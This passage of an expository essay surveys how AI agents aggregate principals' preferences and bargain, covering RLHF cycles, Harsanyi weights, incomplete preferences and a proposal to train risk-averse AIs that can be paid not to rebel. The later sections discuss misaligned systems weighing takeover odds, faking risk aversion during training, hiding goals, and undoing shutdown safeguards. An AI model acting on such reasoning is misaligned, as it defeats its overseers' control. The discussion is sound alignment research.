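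An AI agent that works from a record of its principals' preferences in effect votes sincerely for them, unless it plans ahead. If the warehouse agent knows the broker's offer is coming, it can foresee that choosing Calais would lead to paying the fee, so it stops at Antwerp. Planning ahead protects the agent from the broker but not from whoever sets the order of the choices, because each of the three sites can still win under some order.

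Developers may run into similar cycles when they train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a "reward model" learns to score responses to match their choices. The chatbot then learns to produce high-scoring responses. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that scores can represent the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. It also proves that with three or more people, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible responses grows. The second proof assumes people's rankings are random in a particular way, so it doesn't establish how often real annotators produce cycles.

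A reward model gives each option a single score, which hides a cycle in the principals' preferences without resolving it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that RLHF with several annotators is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking. The three warehouse sites would tie under this rule, so a small quirk in the data could decide between them. Liu and colleagues analyse an alternative that trains two models, each to produce responses that people would prefer to the other's. If no response beats all the others, the trained model randomizes. In the warehouse example it would choose each site a third of the time, which makes it hard to steer but also hard for its principals to predict.

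### Requiring unanimity, or adding up utilities

The agent could instead prefer one site to another only when all three firms do. It would then have no preference between any two of the sites. A slightly lower rent in Antwerp wouldn't change this, because the bakery would still prefer Bremen. So the agent has preferential gaps, and the utility functions that represent its preferences are those of the three firms. Its preferences satisfy transitivity and independence but not completeness.

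This agent is safe from the broker if it follows Thornley's rule, since all three firms prefer Bremen without the fee to Bremen with it. But the agent has no preference on most questions that divide its principals. Something else, such as a default option, has to settle those, and whoever chooses the default gains much of the power that the person setting the order of votes had under majority rule.

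The third possibility is to add the firms' utilities. With equal weights, Bremen scores 19, Antwerp 14 and Calais 13. This agent maximizes expected utility, so its preferences have no cycles or gaps. But if the dairy counts double, Calais scores highest, with 23 to Bremen's 20. Nothing in the firms' preferences shows which weights are right. Even equal weights depend on how each firm's utility is scaled, and the unit of each scale is arbitrary. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which is about AI systems with a duty of loyalty to the people they serve, cites the view that a designer who chooses a rule like this is making a moral choice.

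### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a weighted sum is the only possibility if we want the agent to satisfy the axioms and respect its principals' unanimous preferences. His theorem has four premises:

- Each principal's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
- The agent's preferences satisfy them too.
- If every principal prefers one lottery to another, so does the agent.
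- The agent and all the principals agree on the probabilities.

It follows that the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the principals' utility functions, with fixed weights:

U = w₁·U₁ + w₂·U₂ + … + wₙ·Uₙ

The case of two principals shows where the weights come from. We can plot each policy the agent could follow as a point, with one principal's expected utility on each axis. Since the agent can randomize between policies, the points fill a region with no dents in its edge. If a policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for the other, its point lies on the outer edge, and a straight line can touch the region there without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the ratio of the weights.

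Harsanyi separately argued that the weights should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person she would turn out to be should assign the same probability to being each of them. This argument has the same problem with units.

*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) notes that the theorem also set off a debate about equity. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected that a weighted sum leaves out fairness. If Alice and Bob want the only cake equally, an agent that weights them equally is indifferent between giving it to Alice and tossing a coin for it, but many people would prefer the toss because it gives Bob a chance. An agent that shared this preference would violate independence, because it would be indifferent between giving the cake to Alice and giving it to Bob, yet strictly prefer a coin toss to either.

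### When the principals have different beliefs

The premise that the principals share the same probabilities often fails. Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will hand out one cake tomorrow, and each person's utility equals the size of their share. Alice thinks there is a 0.9 chance of rain, and Bob thinks there is a 0.1 chance. If the robot gives the cake to Alice when it rains and to Bob when it doesn't, each expects 0.9 of a cake. Halving the cake would give them only 0.5 each, so they both prefer the bet.

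No robot with fixed weights and a single probability of rain would strictly prefer this policy. It would have to give Alice more weight than Bob to prefer giving her the cake in the rain, and Bob more weight than Alice to prefer giving him the cake in dry weather, but its weights can't change with the weather. Its forecast makes no difference because it sees the weather before it acts. A robot with equal weights might follow the policy, but it would be just as willing to do the reverse, from which each principal expects only 0.1 of a cake.

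The example is adapted from *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), in which Alice and Bob disagree about the cake's colour. In that version, half a cake is worth 20 to each of them and a whole one is worth 30, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the bet. A robot that weights them equally is no longer indifferent and always halves the cake, which gives them 20 each. If one principal has more than twice the other's weight, that principal always gets the whole cake. Critch and Russell prove that every policy with fixed weights is worse than the bet for at least one of the two.

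Their theorem describes what a Pareto-optimal agent does instead. It starts with weights w_A and w_B, and after any series of observations o, it takes the action that maximizes:

w_A × P_A(o) × EU_A + w_B × P_B(o) × EU_B

P_A(o) is the probability Alice originally assigned to those observations. EU_A is her expected utility from the action, calculated from her own beliefs after updating on the observations. In the rain example with equal starting weights, a wet day leaves Alice with a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob with 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice's weight is now nine times Bob's, so she gets the cake.

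The weights have to shift because the principals judge the policy before they know what will happen. Alice cares about getting cake on a wet day in proportion to how likely she thinks a wet day is. So the agent can please both principals by favouring each in the circumstances that principal considers likely.

Over many observations, this can move nearly all control to one principal. The arithmetic is the same as for the two traders who disagreed about a biased coin. After 500 tosses, an agent that started by serving Alice and Bob equally would typically serve almost only the one who was right about the coin.

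Whether such an agent still maximizes expected utility depends on how we describe the outcomes. Critch and Russell show that its policy is optimal for an imaginary world in which a hidden coin toss decides both whose beliefs are correct and whose preferences matter. The robot behaves as if rain were evidence that Alice's preferences are the ones that matter. Its preferences therefore contain no cycle that a trader could exploit. But someone who watched it only on rainy days and concluded that it simply wanted Alice to have cake would predict its behaviour badly on dry days.

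### Agreements that rest on a mistake

Perhaps an agent should not honour a bet like this. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) describes a result by the economist Philippe Mongin about principals who disagree in both beliefs and tastes. If an agent respects all their unanimous preferences and also maximizes expected utility with a single set of probabilities, it must follow one principal and ignore the rest. Critch and Russell avoid this by giving up the single set of probabilities. Other researchers would rather let the agent go against some unanimous preferences.

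Their reason is that people may agree on a plan only because they disagree about the facts. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) mentions a 2004 example from the economist Itzhak Gilboa and his co-authors, in which two men both want to fight a duel because each expects to win. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) calls this "spurious unanimity". The cake bet is another case. In Critch and Russell's version, the bet gives one person 30 and the other nothing, whatever the cake's colour, whereas halving the cake gives them a total of 40. Each expects to get 7 more from the bet than from halving the cake, but together they get 10 less.

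*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses a weaker condition, called no-betting-Pareto, which requires the agent to respect a unanimous preference only if there is some single set of probabilities under which everyone would gain. The cake bet fails this test because Alice would gain compared with halving the cake only if the chance of a red cake were above 2/3, and Bob only if it were below 1/3.

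The objection is stronger for an AI system that knows more than its principals. If the robot has an excellent weather forecast, it knows which of them is about to lose. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) warns that honouring the principals' separate beliefs is socially suboptimal in such a case, and recommends trying to bring their probabilities together. Critch and Russell partly allow for this by assuming that the principals know each other's beliefs and have already changed their minds as much as they are going to.

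### Why principals might build rival systems

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) wanted to make shared AI systems more attractive, because two countries that can't agree on what a shared system should do may each build their own. A race between them would leave less time to make either system safe. Fixed weights make separate systems more likely because they rule out bets that both countries want.

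Shifting weights have a different weakness, because they give the loser a reason to leave once the bet is settled. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their approach needs principals who will still uphold the contract at that point. The table shows how much this matters in the bet on rain if either principal can withdraw after seeing the weather but before the robot hands out the cake. If one does, each gets a fallback from using a separate robot. The table gives what each principal expects in advance, for two invented values of the fallback.

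| | Fallback worth 0.4 | Fallback worth 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The shared robot halves the cake | They share, and expect 0.5 each | They use separate robots, and expect 0.6 each |
| They bet, and neither can withdraw | They share, and expect 0.9 each | They share, and expect 0.9 each |
| They bet, and either can withdraw | They use separate robots, and expect 0.4 each | They use separate robots, and expect 0.6 each |

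Two fallbacks of 0.6 add up to more than one cake, so at least one principal must be overrating their own robot. Rival countries could easily make the same mistake. They would then refuse a shared system with fixed weights and accept only a binding bet. When each fallback is worth 0.4, a bet that either side can abandon is worse for both than halving the cake.

This is the commitment problem from the bargaining model of war. One could solve it by building a shared system that no principal can withdraw from or switch off. But a country that lost a few bets would then face a powerful system that hardly served it and that it could not stop. A country that foresaw this might well prefer to build its own system.

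Critch lists further obstacles. Pareto optimality is a weak requirement, since a policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob satisfies it. The theorem therefore doesn't determine the starting weights, so the principals have to bargain over them, and each may exaggerate how well it could do alone. They may also misreport their beliefs if this brings them more influence.

### Negotiating norms instead of combining preferences

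Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers should not try to align AI with people's aggregate preferences. One reason they give is that the data developers collect don't capture the preferences that Harsanyi's theorem is about. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Adding up the answers may measure enjoyment, but it leaves out the legal and moral claims of the copyright holders. Similarly, if most annotators don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, a system trained on their average judgment of what is harmful won't avoid that discrimination.

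Their other objections would apply even with perfect data. Some people can't rank all their own options, so they have no utility function to add up. Working out the best plan for all of humanity is computationally intractable, for the same reasons that central planning is difficult. And no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartially benevolent system has an incentive to do so, because developers answer to investors and governments. They are more likely to build a very powerful system that serves their own values.

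One proposal is that the people affected by an AI system should negotiate norms for its particular role. Self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road, for example, and assistants would help their users without harming others. Copyright holders might get a veto over the copying of their work, even if most users wanted to allow it. The parties wouldn't need a common scale of value, only a limited set of rules that each could accept. This is an advantage over a weighted sum of everyone's preferences, since rivals who would never agree on the weights might still agree on a ban.

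The parties may fail to agree on norms too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems could follow the norms people would hypothetically agree to. They add that where a system hardly affects outsiders, little is lost if everyone uses their own system, but they concede that disagreement is more dangerous when systems seriously harm others. Critch's two countries are in that position, so for them the proposal depends on the hope that governments will at least negotiate minimal safety standards.

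Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that negotiation among people with harmful values may endorse those values. Where bribery is normal, the local parties might agree that an assistant should help arrange bribes. They would instead have every system aim at competence within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and leave other differences in values open. These limits would rule out the bribes, but someone still has to choose them and decide how strictly to enforce them. Kazeev and Phan admit that today's assistants have to tolerate some persuasive spin, because users would abandon one that refused to write a sales pitch.

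Getting a machine to follow the norms as people meant them is also difficult. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which favours a similar approach, lists as an open question how to turn written norms into something AI systems can reason about and reliably comply with. Many existing rules also rely on human limits. A rule that lets anyone write to a legislator is harmless while writing takes effort, but it might not be if an AI system could send a million different letters.

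The problem of combining preferences can also recur in the negotiation. If the parties choose norms by majority vote, their choices can form a cycle, and whoever sets the agenda can exploit it. If they require unanimity, a single party can block any change to the existing rules. A hypothetical agreement doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to work out what the parties would agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) explores ways to approximate such agreements with fewer resources. It assumes that their purpose is "mutual benefit", which it defines in terms of people's preferences or welfare, perhaps after aggregating them.

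Agents that follow negotiated norms will often not be expected utility maximizers. An agent that treats a rule as absolute violates continuity. If its norms rule out some options and don't rank the rest, it also violates completeness. Two such agents with different principals may have to bargain over options that neither can rank.

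## Conflict between agents with incomplete preferences

The shared agent preferred one warehouse to another only when all three firms did. This is an example of the usual model of incomplete preferences, in which an agent prefers one option to another only when several utility functions all agree. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) gives conditions under which incomplete preferences over lotteries fit this model, and notes that in some economic applications the decision maker actually consists of several agents.

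An agent may also be unable to settle on one set of probabilities. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) uses a model that allows for both multiple utility functions and multiple probability assignments. An agent with three utility functions and two probability assignments, for example, prefers one option to another only if the first has higher expected utility under all six combinations.

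In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, Bewley (2002) sought to capture the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. He dropped completeness from a version of Savage's axioms and proved that an agent satisfying the rest has one utility function and a set of probability assignments. The agent prefers one option to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every assignment in the set.

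These preferences leave many choices open, so Bewley adds a rule he calls inertia, under which the agent keeps its default unless it prefers an alternative. For example, two people who disagree about the chance of rain won't bet on it unless the lowest probability one of them allows is above the highest the other allows. This would explain why people often disagree but seldom bet. Inertia also blocks money pumps when offers arrive as surprises, because each option the agent accepts becomes its new default, which it leaves only for one it prefers. Bewley claims only that rationality permits inertia, not that it requires it.

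### Vague odds make war harder to start and harder to end

Neither Bewley nor Fearon applies inertia to war, so the following calculation is not theirs. In the earlier bargaining example, A wins with probability 0.6, fighting costs each side 0.1, and both prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize. Now suppose that both sides know only that A's chance of winning, p, is between 0.45 and 0.75. The value of fighting is then:

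A: p − 0.1, which is anything from 0.35 to 0.65

B: 1 − p − 0.1, which is anything from 0.15 to 0.45

If they are already fighting, A will stop only for a share that beats fighting at every probability in the range, so it needs more than 0.65. B needs more than 0.45, which leaves less than 0.55 for A. No settlement satisfies both, so the war continues.

If they are at peace, A attacks only if fighting beats its current share at every probability, which requires that share to be below 0.35. B attacks only if its own share is below 0.15, that is, if A's is above 0.85. Neither attacks while A's share is between 0.35 and 0.85.

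| | A's chance is 0.6 | A's chance is between 0.45 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares for A that would end a war | 0.5 to 0.7 | None |
| Shares for A at which neither side breaks the peace | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.35 to 0.85 |

If w is the width of the range of probabilities, the settlements that would end a war cover a range of c_A + c_B − w, and the divisions that keep the peace cover a range of c_A + c_B + w. In the example, the first is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, which means no settlement would end the war, and the second is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A narrower range of probabilities would have a smaller effect. If p were between 0.55 and 0.65, a share for A between 0.55 and 0.65 could still end the war.

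The same two agents could therefore be peaceful or stuck in a war, depending on where they started. If a treaty lapses into fighting each year unless both sides renew it, war is the default, and A and B could not agree to renew any treaty of this kind. They would keep many treaties that stay in force until somebody attacks, because peace is then the default.

Vagueness can even prevent a war that disagreement would otherwise cause. In the earlier example, A put its chance of winning at 0.6, B put A's chance at 0.35, and no division would satisfy both. If each side allows for an error of 0.05 in either direction, A attacks only if its share is below 0.45, and B attacks only if A's share is above 0.5, so any division between those limits is stable. If they were already fighting, the same vagueness would move their demands further apart.

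A dislike of unknown odds would not by itself produce this pattern. If A and B judged each option by its worst case, A would value fighting at 0.35 and B at 0.15, whether or not they were already at war, so they could end a war as easily as keep the peace. Similarly, Bewley expects agents that judge by the worst case to buy insurance readily and agents with inertia to often turn it down.

### Games with more equilibria

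The example of the two AI agents that share a pool of computing power can show how incomplete preferences affect a game. Suppose each agent also values its users' trust, and gains one unit of trust by sharing and none by grabbing. Each agent's payoff is written as a pair, with computing power first and trust second.

| | Second agent shares | Second agent grabs |
|---|---|---|
| First agent shares | First gets (3, 1), second gets (3, 1) | First gets (0, 1), second gets (4, 0) |
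| First agent grabs | First gets (4, 0), second gets (0, 1) | First gets (1, 0), second gets (1, 0) |

An agent that shares instead of grabbing loses one unit of computing power and gains one unit of trust, whatever the other agent does. If neither agent has an exchange rate between the two, neither prefers one move to the other. All four combinations of moves are then Nash equilibria, in the sense that no agent has another move it prefers. It no longer follows that both agents must grab, as they did in the original game, but it doesn't follow that both will share.

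The mathematician Lloyd Shapley began work on such games after a military study ran into a similar difficulty. Shapley and Rigby (1959), in *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs*, recount that analysts were modelling a battle in which one side moved its forces and the other tried to stop them. Each pair of plans produced a delay and some losses, and the analysts could not find an exchange rate between delay and losses.

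Shapley (1956) proved in *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs* that the equilibria of such a game are exactly those of ordinary games in which each player gives their own fixed weights to the different payoffs. In the computing example, the outcome where only the first agent shares is an equilibrium of the ordinary game in which the first agent values trust more than computing power and the second values computing power more than trust. With K + 1 kinds of payoff, each player's weights can vary in K independent ways. Shapley and Rigby therefore expect a two-player game with directly opposed interests to have a family of equilibria with 2K free parameters, where an ordinary game would have a single solution. They add that this family may still exclude most of the strategies the players could use.

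Bade (2005), in *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, extended this result to a wider class of games, including competition between firms with more than one objective. According to a review of the paper, there are more equilibria because a player with gaps in its preferences finds fewer moves it prefers to its current one, and the usual methods for discarding implausible equilibria seem unlikely to help much. It is also not settled that players would reach an equilibrium of this sort. *A set optimization approach to zero-sum matrix games with multi-dimensional payoffs* (2017) argues that this kind of equilibrium is not the only natural way to extend the theory to incomplete preferences.

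Having more equilibria makes coordination harder, because agents that expect different equilibria may choose moves that don't fit together. Kokkala, Poropudas and Virtanen (2015), in *Rationalizable Strategies in Games With Incomplete Preferences*, point out that a player with incomplete preferences may also have no preference between its equilibrium move and another, and so no clear reason to stick to the equilibrium. They therefore ask which moves are reasonable if the players know only each other's preferences and that nobody will choose a move when another is sure to turn out better.

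In one example, two firms choose how much to produce. Each unit costs 1 to make, and the price is 2 minus the firms' total output. If the firms care only about profit, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. If they also want sales, and have no exchange rate between sales and profit, each may reasonably produce anything from 0 to 1. Both might choose 1, each expecting the other to produce nothing. The price then falls to zero and each firm loses 1. If both firms have even a rough exchange rate, valuing a unit of profit at least as much as four units of sales, the range narrows to between 0.25 and 0.5, and at worst they break even.

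### Fewer conflicts count as costly

By Clifton's definition, an outcome is a costly conflict if all the agents involved prefer some other outcome. An agent that fills a gap in its preferences keeps the preferences it already had, so any conflict that is costly for agents with gaps would still be costly if they filled them. Filling gaps can also turn an outcome into a costly conflict. When one agent shares the computing pool and the other grabs, they get 4 units of computing power between them instead of 6. The agent that shared would prefer mutual sharing, but the one that grabbed has no preference between the two outcomes, so this is not a costly conflict. It would become one if the agent that grabbed filled its gap by valuing trust more than computing power.

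In the war between A and B, too, for each value of p between 0.45 and 0.75, some settlements are better for both sides than fighting. These settlements give A between 0.35 and 0.55 of the prize if p is 0.45, and between 0.65 and 0.85 if p is 0.75, so no single settlement is better for both sides at every value. If the only alternatives are fixed divisions of the prize, the war is not a costly conflict, even though it does each side damage worth 0.1. Clifton considers it quite unlikely that two agents would have no alternative they both prefer to conflict, and gives an agent that wants only to minimize another's utility as an example of how this could happen. Incomplete preferences can also leave agents without such an alternative, even when neither wants to harm the other.

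The people harmed by a conflict may not have such gaps in their preferences. Counting only the conflicts that AI agents would want to avoid could therefore underestimate the harm to humans.

However, A and B would both prefer to settle the matter by a harmless contest that gave A the same chance of winning as the war would. The contest would be worth p to A instead of p − 0.1, whatever p is, and B would also gain 0.1. A lottery that gave A a fixed 60% chance would not work, because fighting might be worth 0.65 to A. Clifton mentions a lottery whose odds depend on the military strength a side has disclosed. If nobody knows the odds of winning the war, the sides would need something more like an accurate simulation of it. AI systems might be able to run one, but the loser would still have to accept the result.

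### Whether gaps matter if an agent has to choose

An agent with incomplete preferences still has to choose, so one might argue that its choices will match those of some agent with complete preferences, which could replace it in the analysis. Bewley describes a version of this argument. Someone who chooses one option over another either will or won't accept a small bribe to reverse the choice, so her behaviour seems to show no gap in her preferences.

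Inertia is one answer, because it makes behaviour depend on the default. During the war, A refuses a share of 0.6, but at peace it doesn't attack even with a share of only 0.4. An agent that assigned fighting a single value could not do both, since a value high enough to justify refusing 0.6 would also justify attacking at 0.4.

However, a maximizer that disliked changing course could behave like A. Suppose it puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and treats any switch between war and peace as a loss of 0.15. Like A, it would demand a share of 0.65 to stop fighting and attack only if its share fell below 0.35. One could tell the two agents apart by giving them better information about the odds, which would make A less attached to its default but wouldn't change how much the maximizer disliked switching.

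The effect of the default is also weaker if an agent expects the offer. In one version of Bewley's rule, inertia applies only to surprises. If A foresaw a peace offer when it planned the war, it could have decided then either to accept or to fight on, and anyone who didn't know its plan could not predict which.

Preference gaps can matter even without inertia. Kokkala and colleagues describe a game in which a player with gaps might make a move that it would never make if its gaps were filled, no matter how they were filled. The table gives a version with invented prizes. The agent prefers more money to less and more islands to fewer, but it can't rank any sum of money against any number of islands.

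| | Rival fights | Rival yields |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | $2 million | $3 million |
| Plan 2 | 3 islands | 2 islands |
| Plan 3 | $1 million | 1 island |

The agent may choose plan 3, because neither of the other plans is sure to turn out better. But if it decides that three islands are worth more than $1 million, plan 2 is better than plan 3 whatever the rival does. If it decides instead that $1 million is worth at least as much as three islands, so is plan 1.

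This example depends on how the agent treats lotteries. A coin toss between plans 1 and 2 gives, on average, $1 million and 1.5 islands if the rival fights, and $1.5 million and one island if the rival yields. An agent that compared plans by these averages would prefer the toss to plan 3. Kokkala and colleagues don't assume that the agent compares plans this way, because they think an agent that can't rank all the outcomes can't be expected to rank lotteries over them.

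The objection works better for equilibria, since Shapley and Bade match each equilibrium between agents with incomplete preferences to one between agents with complete preferences. But an analyst still has to find the right weights, and sometimes there are none. *Nash Equilibria with Incomplete Preferences* (Cerboni Baiardi, Caprari and Molho, 2025) gives an example with two firms that care about profit and revenue, where one equilibrium does not result from any fixed weights on the two goals. Finding it requires a more flexible function in place of the weights.

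A rival that tried to learn an agent's preferences from its past choices could also mistake gaps in those preferences for errors. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that an AI system can make this mistake when it learns from a person's forced choices. The rival might then press the agent to accept a deal that the agent has no preference for.

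### Whether bargaining would fill the gaps

Agents might fill the gaps in their preferences to reach a deal. If A and B both adopted 0.6, the midpoint of their range, they could again choose among settlements that gave A between 0.5 and 0.7.

But each side has a reason to fill the gap in its own favour. A would like B to believe that A puts its chance of winning at 0.75, and B would like A to believe that B puts it at 0.45. Bewley makes this point about wages. A firm and its workers can honestly disagree about what wage is fair even if they have the same information and agree on what fairness means, and no outsider can show which side is right, so each can exaggerate. Bewley suggests that strikes and lockouts may serve to deter exaggeration. The vaguer the question, the greater the losses each side has to threaten, and the more often those losses occur. Trying to fill gaps could therefore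 lead to conflict from private information, though about each side's judgment rather than its strength.

Bewley thinks this explains why firms and workers sign long, simple contracts and often set the next wage by a formula, such as the last wage plus a cost-of-living adjustment. AI agents could use formulas in the same way to avoid reopening questions that neither side can answer.

Kokkala and colleagues prove that filling gaps in agents' preferences never makes a new move reasonable and may rule out moves that were reasonable before. This makes agents easier to predict, but not necessarily more peaceful. If both agents in the computing example decided that trust was worth less than computing power, the only reasonable move left would be to grab the computing power.

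An AI agent may also lack the authority to fill the gaps in its preferences. Roemer (2005), in *Games with vector-valued payoffs and their application to competition between organizations*, relates games like Shapley's to ones in which each player is an organisation whose internal factions bargain with one another. If an agent has gaps because its principals disagree, it can't fill them without taking sides, so the principals may have to reach a deal among themselves before the agent can make one with a rival. Developers may have created the gaps deliberately, since some proposals use them to make agents accept shutdown. An agent that filled them to close a deal could undo that protection.

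## Conflict between agents that treat risk and loss differently

Developers could also try to prevent conflict by shaping how AI systems treat risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, argues that AI companies should consider training their systems so that each extra unit of money or computing power is worth less to them than the last. Such a system would be averse to risk over these resources but would still maximize expected utility.

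### Paying AI systems not to rebel

Suppose an AI system has a goal its developers didn't intend, such as making paperclips, and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, the developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to stop it from trying. They would hardly want to give up that much, and the system might not believe them if they promised to.

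Forethought recommends aiming for the utility function u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw), where w is the system's wealth in dollars and α measures its risk aversion. With α = 0.01, a guaranteed $40 has a utility of 0.33 and a 50% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.32, so the system takes the $40. No amount of wealth can raise its utility above 1. If a failed rebellion would leave it with nothing, the system therefore prefers a guaranteed $100, which has a utility of 0.63, to any rebellion with less than about a 63% chance of success.

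The system doesn't have to be sure of getting paid. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that the developers will keep their promise and a 50% chance that a rebellion would succeed, an offer of about $394 is enough. A system that discounts future money by 10% a year would value that about the same as a wage of 10 cents a day. But if the system thinks payment is less likely than a successful rebellion, and success would bring enormous wealth, no offer is enough.

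Developers wouldn't need to hit an exact value of α. A system 10,000 times less risk-averse would want about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which could still be a good price for the labour of a very capable system. But a system that is too risk-averse may prefer a small, likely gain from stealing to a larger, less likely payment for cooperating. Suppose it can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. It would cooperate if α were 0.01 but steal if α were 0.08.

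An agent with this utility function accepts the same bets whether it has $1 or $1 million, so it wouldn't take more risks as it grew richer. Unlike some other risk-averse agents, it won't accept a gamble it dislikes because it expects to face that gamble many times or because many copies of it will, provided the gambles are independent. It also satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so the usual money pumps don't work on it. Its preferences lead it to choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe, but Forethought concludes that a system would have little reason to abandon them on reflection.

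Forethought considers deals between people and AI systems, but the same utility function would also make two AI systems less likely to fight each other. Suppose two of them dispute a billion dollars, and one would win a fight with probability 0.6. Even if fighting cost nothing, the stronger system would accept any guaranteed payment above $92, and the weaker one any above $51. Both would therefore prefer almost any division of the money to a fight. They could still fight if each had committed to demanding most of the money.

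These deals require few resources because the system's utility has a ceiling. Other forms of risk aversion may not reduce the amount needed nearly as much. For example, if the agent that squares its probabilities, which could make Allais's choices, values resources in proportion to their amount, it values a 50% chance of the universe at 0.5² = 0.25 of the universe. Even a guaranteed offer would have to exceed that amount.

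### Objections to the proposal

A system that is almost certain to win will rebel even if it is guaranteed a payment. In the example, a guaranteed $800 gives the system a utility of 0.9997, so it would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97%. An extremely powerful system might reach that level. Forethought accepts this and puts its hope in the less powerful systems that would probably come first. They would have reason to doubt their chances, because an apparent opportunity to take over might be a test. People could pay them to reveal their goals and to help align their successors. If nobody can yet judge the quality of their alignment research, the developers could promise to pay for it once they can judge it. A payment of about $633 in five years would have the same effect as $394 now. This plan depends on the weaker systems finishing the research before a system arrives that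 no payment can deter.

In an online discussion of the proposal, one critic argued that risk aversion could deprive people of a valuable warning. A risk-neutral system might attempt a takeover with little chance of success, and its failure would alarm people more than a paid confession would. A risk-averse system might instead take payments until it could win safely. Thornley replied that even the risk-neutral system would probably wait until its chance of success was above 1%, which is a lot of risk to accept for a warning. People might also dismiss a failed attempt as a malfunction. With a risk-averse system, anyone who doubted that it was misaligned could give it money, tell it to donate that money to a particular charity, and see whether it obeyed.

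The critic still thought a failed takeover would be stronger evidence, but would probably choose risk-averse systems if developers could reliably produce them. The critic also worried that developers would keep retraining any system that accepted a deal until it stopped accepting deals, which could leave them with a system that was better at hiding its goals.

A rival might also outbid the developers. Forethought answers that a system with this utility function cares more about an offer's credibility than its size. If it sees a 51% chance that its developers will pay it $394, and at most a 50% chance that a rival will keep its promise, it will turn down the rival's offer of the whole universe. But if the rival's promises are more credible than the developers', the rival could buy the system's cooperation for a few hundred dollars.

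The most serious doubt is whether risk aversion learned from small gambles would carry over to a real chance of taking over, which nobody can safely use for training. In the first experiments that Forethought cites, researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on choices between options with astronomically large prizes. The share of safe choices rose from about 2% to about 70%, which is still far too low for a safeguard.

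In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to behave as though they always had a description of a risk-averse character in front of them. The training did not include the test's format, a menu of options with numerical probabilities. The researchers also altered the test, for example by replacing the numbers with words such as "likely" or making the model act through a software tool. On four altered versions, the best character-trained copies of two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46–57% for copies trained on the menus. For two Gemma models, training on the menus worked at least as well as character training. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and turned down bets it should have accepted. All four models came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, which was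 unintended.

These tests used imaginary money. The choices may not carry over to real opportunities, since Zhou and Ackerman found that models didn't work harder for outcomes they claimed to prefer. A system that already had a hidden goal could also fake risk aversion during training. Forethought hopes that risk aversion is simple enough for a system to learn before it becomes capable of such deception, but admits this is speculative.

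### Losses and entitlements

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory as a description of how people choose under risk. Three of its ideas matter for bargaining:

- Reference points: people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some level, such as what they have now or feel entitled to.
- Loss aversion: a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size.
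- Diminishing sensitivity: each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. For example, the difference between losing $100 and $200 feels larger than the difference between losing $1,100 and $1,200.

In the theory, people also misweigh probabilities, but the examples here leave that out. The following calculations apply the theory to Fearon's model of war, which Kahneman and Tversky did not do.

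In the earlier bargaining example, A wins a prize worth 1 with probability 0.6, fighting costs each side 0.1, and both prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. Now suppose that each side has a reference point of 0.5 and counts losses double. If A fights and wins, it ends up with 0.9, a gain of 0.4. If it loses, it ends up with −0.1, a loss of 0.6. The value of fighting to each side is:

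A: 0.6 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = −0.24

B: 0.4 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.56

A settlement that leaves A with 0.38 is a loss of 0.12, which counts as −0.24, so A accepts anything above 0.38. By the same reasoning, B accepts anything above 0.22. The bargaining range is now 0.38 to 0.78, twice as wide as before. Loss aversion makes peace easier here because a war could leave either side with a large loss.

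The result can reverse if both sides feel entitled to more than half. Suppose each has a reference point of 0.7, still counts losses double, and has a sensitivity that diminishes with the square root of the gain or loss. Then the value of fighting is:

A: 0.6 × √0.2 − 2 × 0.4 × √0.8 = −0.45

B: 0.4 × √0.2 − 2 × 0.6 × √0.8 = −0.89

A now demands at least 0.65, because it values a loss of 0.05 at −2 × √0.05 = −0.45. B demands at least 0.5, which leaves A at most 0.5. No settlement satisfies both, so they fight.

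The table shows A's possible shares under each combination of assumptions, with losses counted double throughout.

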